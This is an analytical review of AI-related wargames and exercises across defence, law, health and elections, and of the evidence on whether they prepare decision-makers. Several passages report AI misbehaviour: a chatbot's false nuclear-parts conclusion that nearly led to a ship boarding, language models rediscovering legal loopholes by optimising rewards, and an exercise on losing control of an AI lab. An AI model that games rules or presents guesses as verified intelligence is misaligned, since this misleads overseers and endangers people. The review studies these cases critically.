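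ARI proposes a Crisis Simulation Center under a "Wargaming Czar" who reports to the Secretary. The czar could make the services share data, bring in senior decision-makers and publish lessons every year. A central office would probably improve data sharing, but one faulty model could spread to every service, and players might be less frank if their mistakes were permanently recorded.

AI does little about the problem in ARI's own story, where the Secretary already has more reports than anyone can read. Games that take hours instead of months would produce many more. The fourth barrier seems the most urgent, because unless someone can measure whether games work, nobody will know whether AI has improved them.

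### Can AI only support human players?

The strongest case for keeping AI in a secondary role comes from *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* by Ellison and Shepherd (2025) of the University of Lancashire. They treat a wargame as a thought experiment in which players face an opponent, form a mental picture of the situation and use it to make decisions. The game's main product is those decisions and what they reveal about the players' thinking.

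For Ellison and Shepherd, the value of a decision in a wargame depends on how faithfully it reflects the player's understanding of the situation, so a decision can be valuable even if it fails. Dice may ruin a good plan, and two players may make the same move for different reasons. AI can help to design, present and run the game, and to analyse the decisions afterwards. But they conclude that as long as the purpose is to assess and improve human decision-making, AI "can only ever play a supporting role", though possibly an invaluable one.

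This is hard to dispute, partly because it is nearly true by definition. Ellison and Shepherd define a wargame as something with human players, and officers aren't practising if a model makes their decisions. An AI enemy can still fit the argument, since the attachés in the Arctic game had to do their own thinking. An AI umpire fits less well, because Ellison and Shepherd want players to know the rules in advance, and the models in *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* didn't reliably follow them.

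The argument is less helpful when officers will use AI to make the real decision. Ellison and Shepherd exclude AI that augments or replaces players from their paper's scope, and that exclusion now covers a lot of military work. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts built dozens of prototype apps with staff at US Transportation Command during the 2026 war with Iran. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

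These officers now work with AI, so a game without it doesn't prepare them for their job. They need to judge the AI's advice much as they would judge a subordinate's report, which means the game has to include the AI and its mistakes. Including AI also makes Ellison and Shepherd's test of a good result harder to apply, because if an officer agrees with a chatbot and orders a boarding, the order may reflect the officer's understanding or only the chatbot's advice.

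Organisers can partly separate officers' own skill from the effect of AI advice by giving three similar groups the same crisis. One group gets no AI, one gets accurate AI advice and one gets wrong AI advice. If the group with wrong advice does much worse than the group with no AI, its officers were following the AI instead of checking it. The exercise is still meant to train human judgement, as Ellison and Shepherd want, including judgement about when to trust the AI.

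### The Chinese ship

A real case of this kind became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later, Biddle (2026) covered it for The Intercept in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* and complained that the AI industry's fears of extinction had overshadowed it.

The incident took place that spring, during the war with Iran. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's sources described:

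1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
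4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon didn't respond to its questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command didn't immediately respond either. Accounts differ on who discovered that AI had generated the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst, whereas Schuler and The Straits Times credit officials. The difference matters for training because an analyst catching an error before anyone acts is a different safeguard from a commander's staff catching it with aircraft in the air.

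One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That may be right, but both governments would still have had several chances to back down after a boarding. The evidence shows that a boarding nearly happened, but how close the two countries came to war is a guess.

People, not the chatbot, made every decision that moved the ship closer to being boarded. The second use of AI was perhaps the more harmful, because it put a guess into the format that officers associate with checked intelligence without adding any evidence. CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the output. Yet the Pentagon announced a strategy in January to give three million civilian and military staff access to AI models.

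Even a fairly accurate chatbot will produce such reports if enough analysts use it. Suppose they ask about 1,000 ships, two of which carry nuclear parts. If the chatbot identifies both and is wrong about only 1 percent of the others, it will also flag about ten innocent ships. Only two of the roughly 12 alarms are correct, and an officer who sees one well-written alarm has no way to know about the others.

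### Had anyone rehearsed it?

The closest published scenario involving the same two countries is probably a game run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account by a journalist who took part, describes congressional-style staffers and China experts playing senior Chinese military leaders in a Taiwan crisis set in May 2026. An AI-enabled defensive system helps push the crisis out of control. The game prepared players for a machine that acts too fast, whereas in the real incident people acted on something false that the machine had written.

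In the CIA's April 2025 game, only one of six players asked the AI assistant for its sources. This came closer to the analyst's mistake, though the game wasn't about a ship or a false report. The warning appeared in the CIA's own journal about a year before the incident, but as an observation about how people used a new tool. Armed forces may also have rehearsed a false AI report in a classified exercise.

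Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can flood decision-makers with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. Because some of the danger comes from haste, an exercise on this would need a time limit as well as a false report.

The exercise would be cheap to run. Officers on a simulated watch could receive 20 intelligence reports in the standard format over a morning, including four in which an AI had introduced an error. Anyone who asked could see the original manifests and intercepts. An officer who believes every report will be right about 16 of them but will board four ships by mistake. One who believes none will avoid those mistakes but miss 16 real warnings. The organisers should count the two kinds of error separately and record how long it takes for someone to ask to see the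 manifest.

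## Uses in law, health and other professions

Outside the armed forces, law already has the closest equivalent to wargames. Law students and attorneys prepare for hearings in moot courts, where someone plays the judge and interrupts with hard questions. Well-funded lawyers can hire former judges for this, while others practise in front of a mirror with index cards.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could play US Supreme Court justices. Human readers often found the simulated questions realistic, and they covered most of the important legal issues. But the models asked too few kinds of question and were too agreeable. In one test, an advocate suddenly gave up and argued for the other side. A real justice would surely challenge this, and a lawyer who rehearses with a model that doesn't may be worse off than one who rehearses with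 index cards. Newer models may do better.

### A lawsuit between AI players

Moot courts train lawyers to answer a judge, but much of a lawsuit takes place between the two sides. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates this part. At each step, the plaintiff or defendant chooses from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, offering a settlement or asking the judge to punish the other side. Written rules determine which moves are allowed and what they cost. For example, a defendant's bankruptcy filing blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps. The judge is a set of probabilities. A permissive judge grants 65 percent of motions and seldom imposes sanctions, while a strict one grants 35 percent and is much more likely to impose them.

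Badhe compared four kinds of player. The win rate counts a settlement as half a win. The rating comes from a tournament in which every kind played every other, and the exploit score measures how much cost, delay and pressure a player imposes on its opponent.

| Player | How it chooses moves | Win rate | Rating | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | By trial and error over 300 practice cases | 74% | −98 | 1 |
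| Hybrid | A learning program picks a tactic, then GPT-4o picks the move | 57% | +100 | 1 |
| Language model | GPT-4o picks the move | 43% | +96 | 11 |
| Fixed rules | A simple procedure written by hand | 25% | −98 | 24 |

The learning agent won most often but had almost the worst rating, probably because it had trained only against the fixed-rules player, the only opponent it had an advantage over in the tournament. The hybrid did well against every opponent.

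In one chain of tactics, the plaintiff confers with the defendant, requests documents held by ten people, and offers to settle. It then requests documents from 12 people and from another eight. The defendant asks the judge for protection and keeps responding. Each request is modest enough to avoid sanctions, but the defendant's costs keep rising, which makes the settlement more attractive.

Badhe's description of such chains as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them, is only partly true. The learning agent earned points for increasing its opponent's burden, the hybrid's list of tactics included delay, and GPT-4o's instructions described filing for bankruptcy as a good way to delay. Part of the exploit score divides the opponent's fees by the player's own, so a player that spends almost nothing can score very highly. This may be why the weakest player appears to be the most ruthless.

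The paper's figures also don't support Badhe's claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduce exploitation. The average exploit score was 24.6 with the mildest judge tested and 25.7 with the harshest, a difference well within the margin of error. Badhe acknowledges that he hasn't checked any of this against real cases. *LegalSim* is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence about courts.

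### Finding loopholes before a rule takes effect

Lawmakers could use a similar method to look for loopholes in a draft rule. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules that people had once exploited and removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes. They then trained a small language model to score as well as possible under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed.

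For drug patents, the model found tactics in roughly the historical order. It first found a way to repeatedly delay cheaper competitors, which Congress restricted in 2003, and then the practice of paying competitors to stay out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. After that, it found tactics that Congress has debated but not yet banned.

The training may not have been necessary. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model for many plans, it found 54 percent of the historical loopholes. On rules set in fictional worlds, it outperformed the trained model, 61 percent to 52. The model may have already read about the historical loopholes. Still, a parliament could afford to ask a model for a few hundred plans, and today's best models would probably find more than this small one.

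Harsher penalties didn't help much here either. Making them up to 20 times larger delayed the discovery of the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. When the researchers banned a trick, the model often found a version that worked the same way but obeyed the new wording.

A game might test a draft rule that hospitals must report every error by "an AI system that makes a diagnosis". Teams would play hospitals, developers and insurers, each trying to comply as cheaply as possible, with a language model suggesting plans. The developers could relabel their product "decision support", so that a doctor formally makes every diagnosis and there is nothing to report. The drafters would then change the rule to cover any AI output that a doctor sees before making a diagnosis, and the teams would try again. Lawyers would have to umpire, because a model will also suggest tricks that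 no court would accept. Liu and colleagues likewise want experts to check every loophole before anyone acts on it.

The drafters also need to know when to stop looking for flaws. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) proposes testing AI systems on a new bill with deliberate flaws, and the same method can estimate how many flaws a game has missed. If the drafters plant ten flaws and the players find six of them, plus 12 genuine ones, the bill may contain about 20 genuine flaws in total (12 divided by 0.6), with eight still hidden. This assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the genuine ones. The drafters must remove the planted flaws afterwards.

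Researchers have already tried parts of this. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) sets out strategies that companies might use to get around the EU's AI Act. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a language model found an apparently new way to reduce US taxes. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models played the lawmakers, proposing rules for AI and voting on them. They earned points for getting their own rule accepted, whether or not it would have worked.

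### Judges mostly discuss AI

AI makes evidence easier to fake, so judges have good reason to rehearse. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes how a litigant could obtain a certified copy of a false document and present it as authentic. One judge wondered whether she would now "have to question a source of evidence that has traditionally been reliable".

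So far, judges seem to have discussed AI-generated evidence but not held exercises on it. The Northwestern Buffett Institute's *AI and Authenticity in Courts* reports on a discussion between judges and practitioners about deepfakes and other AI-generated evidence. Members of Congress took part in the July 2026 tabletop exercise on China and Taiwan, but they were responding to cyberattacks, not testing a law.

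A mock hearing would be easy to organise. One side could produce a certified property deed, and the other could call it a forgery an hour before the hearing, when no expert is available until the following week. The judge would have to decide whether to admit the deed, delay the case or ask the records office how it checks what people file.

### Which professions suit a wargame

Wargames are most useful when people must decide quickly, because a group with three months can commission a study instead. They also help when several bodies share the necessary powers and each may expect another to act. They are useful against an opponent too, since a written plan can't show how the opponent will try to get around it.

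The last condition is a shortage of real cases. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant as saying, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". For ordinary computer failures, by contrast, hospitals can learn a lot from records of past outages before inventing scenarios. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* cites a 20-year analysis of 39 outages that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals. All of them closed an emergency department, and 44 percent affected several sites at once.

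The table applies these conditions to six fields. The ratings are rough, and a particular problem may differ from the rest of its field.

| Field | Time to decide | Who shares the powers | Opponent | Real cases | Most useful format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Hours or days | Regulators, ministries, hospitals, suppliers | Hackers, or nobody | Many outages, few large AI failures | Wargame or tabletop |
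| Elections | Hours or days | Election offices, police, platforms, courts | Yes | Some | Wargame with attackers and defenders |
| Policing | Minutes to weeks | Police, banks, platforms | Yes | Many frauds, fewer run by AI | Matrix game |
| Emergency management | Minutes or hours | Many agencies | Seldom | Many disasters, few caused by AI | Existing tabletop with AI added |
| Insurance | Usually weeks | Insurers, regulators, courts | Fraudsters | Few large AI losses | Calculation, then a game about disputes |
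| Education | Usually months | Mostly one institution | Students avoiding rules | Many | Policy review and training |

### Health services practise for outages and plan for AI

Of these six fields, only emergency management has held more exercises than health services. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) describes the first national tabletop exercise for the American health sector, held online in July 2026. Participants dealt with a failure of login systems and outside suppliers. The recap doesn't mention AI, but hospitals would face many of the same problems if an AI supplier failed.

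An average of more than 500 people took part over eight hours, so each would have had less than a minute to speak. They could also use chat and polls, and they exchanged contacts and ways of asking for help. An event this size is good for introducing people to each other, but it can't test what any one hospital would do.

UHN, a hospital network in Toronto, ran a smaller exercise to test changes to its emergency plan. It had made the changes because a faulty switch brought down its systems in January 2023. Nearly 50 of its leaders took part.

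The English health service has begun a series of exercises about AI. *AI in Healthcare Simulation Programme* (Chacon, 2026) describes a one-day session in which 40 to 50 leaders and operational staff decide which AI tools to adopt, expand or stop in a model of their own local system. An observer follows each group, and the hosts receive a written report. The programme chose seven host systems in September 2026. Everyone who answered its pilot survey had made a new professional contact, but this provides little evidence about their decisions.

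RAND Europe has also held a game on regulating AI in health care. Zwarts and Palicka report in *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* that players acting as policymakers chose strict, moderate or minimal regulation for tools such as automatic transcription of doctors' appointments. They usually agreed within minutes. Real regulation takes years partly because companies, doctors and patients' groups fight over it, so the quick agreement suggests the game needed players with something to lose.

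Zwarts and Palicka want harder games. In one of their scenarios, AI-enhanced ransomware paralyses the National Health Service (NHS), deepfake videos spread lies about the government's response, and a foreign power manipulates the market for critical minerals. The deepfakes belong in the same game as the ransomware, because ministers would have to calm patients while fighting the attack. Mostly different people would deal with the market manipulation, so it could probably be a separate game.

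### Fraud, fake videos and a simulated election

Zwarts and Palicka propose a matrix game for police about cryptocurrency scams. Groups play criminals, law enforcement, industry and the financial sector as fraud spreads faster than the authorities can respond. The format suits the subject well because a bank may be able to freeze an account in minutes while the police need evidence first, and the players acting as criminals can look for gaps between their responses.

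Their other proposal is about terrorists using deepfakes. Police, health officials and social media companies would have to identify the videos and respond without losing public trust. Organisers could add one genuine video that looks fake. If the players dismiss it along with the others, they will learn that suspicion can also lead them to reject real footage.

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week game about election manipulation, played by 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities. Each team ran up to 40 AI-driven accounts on an invented social network and tried to swing a presidential election. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens whose opinions could change as they read posts. Teams earned points for changing opinions and for getting likes and reposts.

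The teams produced more than seven million posts, about 60 percent of everything on the network. Some had planned subtle campaigns but switched to spam when they saw that quantity scored better. This matches a common complaint about real social media, although here the scoring system caused it.

Of the 256 students who answered a survey beforehand, 83 answered again afterwards, and they were no more confident about spotting bots. This may not mean the teaching failed, because someone who has just built 40 convincing bots has good reason to be less confident. Asking students to tell real accounts from fake ones would have measured their skill rather than their confidence.

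More worryingly, students reported much less guilt, shame and anxiety about spreading misinformation after the game, though their stated ethical views hardly changed. There was no comparison group, so the game may not have caused the change, but it did reward students for manipulation for a month and gave nobody the job of stopping it. Vassar and colleagues plan to add a defensive side and to reward lasting changes of opinion more than volume. Election officials would need both changes even more, since their job is entirely defensive.

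### Disasters, insurance and universities

Emergency managers already run tabletop exercises, which *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* describes as a popular way to rehearse roles and communication without the trouble of a full-scale drill. They could add AI to these exercises, for instance with a scenario in which an AI flood-warning system sends ambulances to the wrong district.

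AI can also write the exercise. In May 2026 the University of Rochester Medical Center taught hospital emergency managers to write prompts that tell a model what role to take, what to write, for whom and in what format. This should save hours of work, at least on familiar emergencies such as evacuations.

Insurers should usually begin with a spreadsheet calculation. If an insurer covers 200 hospitals for up to £5 million each, and 60 of them rely on the same AI supplier, one failure could cost it up to £300 million. A game would be more useful for exploring the dispute afterwards, when a hospital calls the failure a cyberattack, the supplier calls it a medical error and the policy covers only one of them.

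Universities mostly use role play for teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included classes in which students defended a recommendation to a demanding simulated executive or built AI agents that bargained with an AI counterpart. The reported improvement is for all the AI teaching tools together, so it isn't clear how much the role play contributed.

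### An illustration: the scan sorter that fails quietly

The following exercise is invented, including its legal powers and numbers. It is for a health regulator, and takes three hours with 13 players.

In the scenario, forty hospitals use ScanSort, an AI system that marks emergency brain scans as urgent or routine. Doctors read urgent scans within an hour and the rest in order of arrival, which can take a day. The hospitals do 4,000 scans a day, including 1,200 of patients over 75. Without ScanSort, staff can sort only 1,000 scans a day by hand. The players don't know that an update two weeks ago made the system miss bleeding in older patients.

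This sort of failure is realistic. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns that medical AI can be confidently wrong without anyone noticing, and that it may perform worse on age groups missing from its training data. According to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026), the UK government has accepted 44 recommendations on AI in health care and plans to monitor AI devices throughout their use, so a regulator may see more early warnings in future.

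| Role | Can do alone | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator (4 players) | Restrict or suspend ScanSort nationwide; demand the developer's data | Move hospital staff |
| Health ministry (2) | Pay for extra staff | Overrule the regulator |
| One large and one small hospital (4) | Switch ScanSort off locally | See other hospitals' error reports |
| Developer (2) | Go back to the old version | Release a new version without approval |
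| Patients' group (1) | Speak to the press | See confidential data |

Turn one begins on Monday morning, when the small hospital reports three missed bleeds in two weeks, all in patients over 75. Twenty minutes later, the developer reports that ScanSort's overall accuracy hasn't changed. This is true, because bleeds in older patients are a small share of all scans. Then a news site reports that another hospital has blocked an AI tool.

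The news story is about a different product and is meant to distract players. It is based on a real case in ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), in which an American health organisation blocked a tool after a doctor entered information from more than 100 patient records. Players who don't ask why the hospital blocked the tool may mistake a privacy problem for evidence that ScanSort is failing.

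The regulator has an hour to decide whether to leave ScanSort in use, restrict it or suspend it. Suspension would leave 3,000 scans a day unsorted. If staff sorted only the older patients' scans by hand, 200 a day would be left over. The developer could also restore the old version, which has a known security weakness. That would mean admitting a fault, so the developer's players will offer it only if somebody asks.

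**Turn two, Thursday morning.** The umpire applies the consequences of Monday's decision.

| Monday's decision | Situation on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Leave in use | Five more missed bleeds and one death; a newspaper has the error reports |
| Restrict for patients over 75 | 600 older patients' scans unsorted; one hospital is secretly using ScanSort for them |
| Suspend | 9,000 scans unsorted; a young patient has died after waiting all day |
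| Restore the old version | Sorting works again, but hackers have entered one hospital |

In every case, the developer now offers a repaired version that found all the bleeds in 300 test scans of older patients. A system that misses 1 percent of bleeds would still pass such a test about one time in 20 (0.99 to the 300th power is 0.05). The regulator must decide whether to approve the repaired version, on what conditions, and whether to have hospitals recheck the older patients' scans from the two weeks before Monday. Rechecking all 16,800 scans would take staff almost 17 days if they did nothing else.

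The organisers should decide how to measure success before play begins. The regulator passes a turn if, within the hour, it issues a written order that cites a power it has and tells each body what to do. Both hospital teams must also confirm privately that they have the staff to obey. No option is automatically right, and a clear order can still be a bad one, so a radiologist and a lawyer should rate each order separately. The regulator can repeat the exercise six months later with a different fault and compare the results.

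A real organiser would replace the invented powers with the ones the regulator has in law. This may be the most useful part of the preparation, particularly if the regulator's lawyers disagree about what those powers are.

### When something simpler works better

The ScanSort exercise can't show whether a real product misses bleeds in older patients, which requires running the product on scans with known results and comparing age groups. Managers can guess how long their hospital could cope without its imaging system, but *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures during a cyberattack* uses a computer model to estimate this from the flow of patients. That estimate would also be a good starting figure for a game.

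Some tests need human participants but not a simulated crisis. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, medical trainees handed over simulated patients while an AI system listened and took notes. Trainees changed the way they spoke when they knew the system was recording, which a test of the software alone would have missed.

A judge who has to rule on a suspicious video the same day needs a list of questions to ask. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* provides two bench cards for this purpose, short guides that a judge can keep at hand. A mock hearing could test whether the cards work, but it wouldn't replace them.

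Universities can find many gaps in their AI rules by reading them. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a method that applies a university's published policies to increasingly capable AI systems. It identifies the first level of capability at which the policies no longer give a complete answer. Anyone can check this result against the documents, and no meeting is needed. The method doesn't show whether staff follow the policies.

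Individual skills usually call for ordinary training rather than a wargame. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) has trainee reviewers assess fictional projects, such as an AI companion for families called NeverAlone, and propose changes that are technically and organisationally feasible. The trainees need repeated practice and feedback more than they need an opponent.

The same is true of hospital staff who must work on paper when computers fail. *When healthcare systems go dark*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, recommends regular training as well as exercises that include long outages and partial failures. But a manager who wants to know whether night staff can find the paper forms should ask them during their shift.

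## Whether exercises make decision-makers better prepared

Hardly anyone has tried to test whether ministers handle a real AI crisis better after spending an afternoon on an invented one. This is much harder than testing whether hospital staff know where the paper forms are, which a manager can do in one night shift.

"Better prepared" can mean four things. After playing the game about criminals breaking into hospital computers, officials may know more, for instance which law lets the ministry disconnect a hospital. They may judge better, so that in a new case they ask for the most important fact before giving an order. Their ministry may change a plan or pay for something it lacked, such as staff who can test AI models. And the ministry may respond better to a real attack than it would have without the game.

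Any of these can happen without the others. An official can learn the law and still fail to act in a crisis. A ministry can improve its plan because one player pushed the change through, even if the other players forgot the game.

Organisers most often measure whether people liked the exercise, rather than whether it made them better prepared. In the Kirkpatrick model, a common way to evaluate training, this is called "reaction" and ranks below learning, behaviour and results. For example, Rosen and Kerr (2024) found that students at the US Naval War College considered a wargame a valuable way to learn. That finding helps someone planning a course, but people can enjoy a course that teaches them little.

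### What AI exercises have measured

A few exercises run with AI have tested participants' knowledge. In *EduSOC* (2026), 50 students worked in a simulated security centre alongside AI systems that responded to incidents. Their average test score rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10. Most of the gain came from 19 postgraduate security students, who improved by 1.95 points. The 11 management undergraduates, who have more in common with most ministers, improved by only 0.09. The security students started with the lowest scores, so some of their improvement may be a return to their usual level.

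In *AgentBnB* (2025), a cyber exercise supported by a language model, four volunteers played about five turns each and answered a questionnaire only afterwards. This trial can show that the software works, but not that anybody learned from it.

Exercises about AI often try to make officials take a danger more seriously, but organisers shouldn't count a change of belief as success. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about a book on AI and human extinction. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. If a wargame produced the same rise, the organisers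 would need a comparison group to know whether the game had done more than a talk would, and they still wouldn't know whether the new estimates were better.

No published AI exercise seems to have tested whether players make better decisions afterwards. Girven writes that RAND's sessions show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. But neither RAND nor Shamir and colleagues have published decision scores that could be compared with earlier ones.

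The clearest example of institutional change is still the playbook that CISA produced with the help of its two AI exercises. The US Army may provide another. In the Army's second AI tabletop exercise, executives from 14 technology companies and staff from US Cyber Command faced AI-driven attacks on military networks during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether people should be less involved in cyber defence during a war than in peacetime. If the Army writes a rule on this and names the exercise as a reason, that would be an institutional change too.

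Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how organisations with and without such practice handled a real AI incident.

### Better evidence from medicine and the armed forces

Other fields have run exercises for much longer, but most of their evidence is also thin. RAND ran 31 public health tabletops between 2003 and 2006. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) evaluated them using participants' self-assessments, evaluation forms and after-action reports. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) reports that an October 2023 search of a large database found 418 papers on tabletop exercises, almost none of which analysed data on what participants had learned.

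Emergency medicine has some of the best studies. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* narrowed about 2,700 records to 13 suitable studies. Ten measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning, and eight measured performance within the exercise. Only two measured how people behaved afterwards, and three measured results for their organisations. The one randomised trial, of 83 paramedic students in Thailand, was also the only study to test whether participants remembered what they had learned. It tested them after a week, but a minister might have to remember a lesson for years.

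Military studies have similar problems. In *The Effect of Simple Role-Playing Games on the Wargaming Step*, McConnell, Gerges and colleagues (2018) had 32 officers at the US Army's staff college play Kriegsspiel before they tested a battle plan. Another 79 tested theirs without playing. Everyone then took a quiz on the military situation. By one marker's scores, the players did significantly better on one question in each of the quiz's two parts. Both questions were about their own side's forces. The other marker's scores showed no significant differences.

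With six questions in the second part, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 32 players also came from two groups of 16, so one good instructor could explain the gain. Faculty observers did think the players were better at spotting opportunities in their later planning.

Reviews of this field are cautious. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026), in *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education*, examined 15 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Many reported gains in engagement, understanding or decision-making, but the studies measured learning inconsistently and seldom followed students for long. Whitney, Temby and Stephens, in *A review of the effectiveness of game-based training for dismounted soldiers*, found the evidence for training soldiers with computer games "not compelling". Weak studies can easily miss a real benefit,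 so this finding doesn't show that the games fail.

### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

The most useful evidence from a real crisis comes from Manchester. In Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise on 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, discussed how they would handle a major incident. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff dealt in real time with 187 simulated casualties from a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

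Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of them in Manchester, who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

| What responders reported | Exercised (36) | Not exercised (50) |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them (average score) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
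| How effective their own response was (average score) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| How well their organisation handled command and coordination (average score) | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |

The survey compared the groups on 18 measures like these, and only the first differed significantly. That difference is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, even with 18 comparisons. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but they didn't rate their response significantly higher or find their roles significantly clearer.

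This may be because the exercises helped both groups. The region had an unfinished plan for sending casualties to different hospitals, and one interviewee said managers wouldn't have used it that night if Socrates hadn't given them confidence in it. Using the plan benefited everyone, including staff who had never attended an exercise. A survey that compares colleagues in the same hospitals can't detect a benefit they share, which is a good reason for future studies to compare whole organisations.

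Some interviewees described specific effects. One had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for patients with head injuries, and said this changed who went to surgery first. This is stronger evidence than a feeling of preparedness because it concerns a particular decision. But the interviewees were volunteers speaking from memory at least five months after the attack. Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "strong" and "objective", which overstates it, since the study relies on what people said about themselves.

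The format also seems to have mattered. Of the 28 respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who took part in Elsa. The comparison is imperfect because eight people attended both and Elsa was mainly for commanders. Still, most AI exercises for governments are discussions like Elsa, and their organisers can't count on a real crisis that closely resembles the scenario happening in the same city within two months.

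### Leaders at a climate simulator

Few studies of emergency exercises involve politicians or chief executives, but a recent study of climate workshops does. In these facilitated workshops, 949 decision-makers, including state representatives, foreign service officers and executives, tried out policies in a computer model called En-ROADS. Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* that participants gained knowledge, felt more personally connected to the issue and felt more able to do something about it. UMass Lowell (2026) reports that they also became better at identifying popular measures that achieve little, such as tree planting.

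However, only about 32 percent of participants completed both surveys, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. If 60 percent of those who completed both later took some action and nobody else did, the rate among all participants would be about 19 percent. Some of the researchers also belong to the organisations that developed the model.

An earlier study of a climate role play, *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, had matching surveys from around 850 people. Their knowledge, sense of urgency, hope and intention to act rose by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. These gains are small but worth having if they last.

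It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. Questions in medicine and climate policy often have an accepted answer, such as which category a casualty belongs in or how much a climate model estimates tree planting would achieve. There is none for whether a president should threaten China or ask for its help when nobody knows who launched an attack. AI exercises can probably teach legal powers, contacts and procedures about as well as other exercises do, but when organisers say that players' judgement about AI has improved, they may only mean that the players now agree with them.

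### What four runs or 43 games can support

Organisers also use repeated games as evidence of how people decide. In Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, all four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing. That result could still occur if only about half of all similar groups would want one. If the proportion were 47 percent, four independent groups would all want the channel about 5 percent of the time. The organisers could therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that at least 47 percent of similar groups would want it.

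By the same reasoning, if an event occurs in none of the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, its frequency in such games is probably no higher than about 7 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/43)).

| Number of independent runs | If it happens in every run, its frequency is at least | If it never happens, its frequency is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 43 | 93% | 7% |

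Each figure in the last two columns is a separate 95 percent bound that assumes the runs are independent. Real runs share a scenario, an organiser and often a circle of players. If the 43 games carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper bound rises from 7 to 26 percent. If all four groups in Robot Insurgency asked for the channel because they read the idea in the same briefing, the four runs are closer to one independent run, and the lower bound falls to 5 percent. The bound for an absent event also assumes that somebody would have noticed and recorded the event, but the main record of many of the 43 games is the facilitators' memories.

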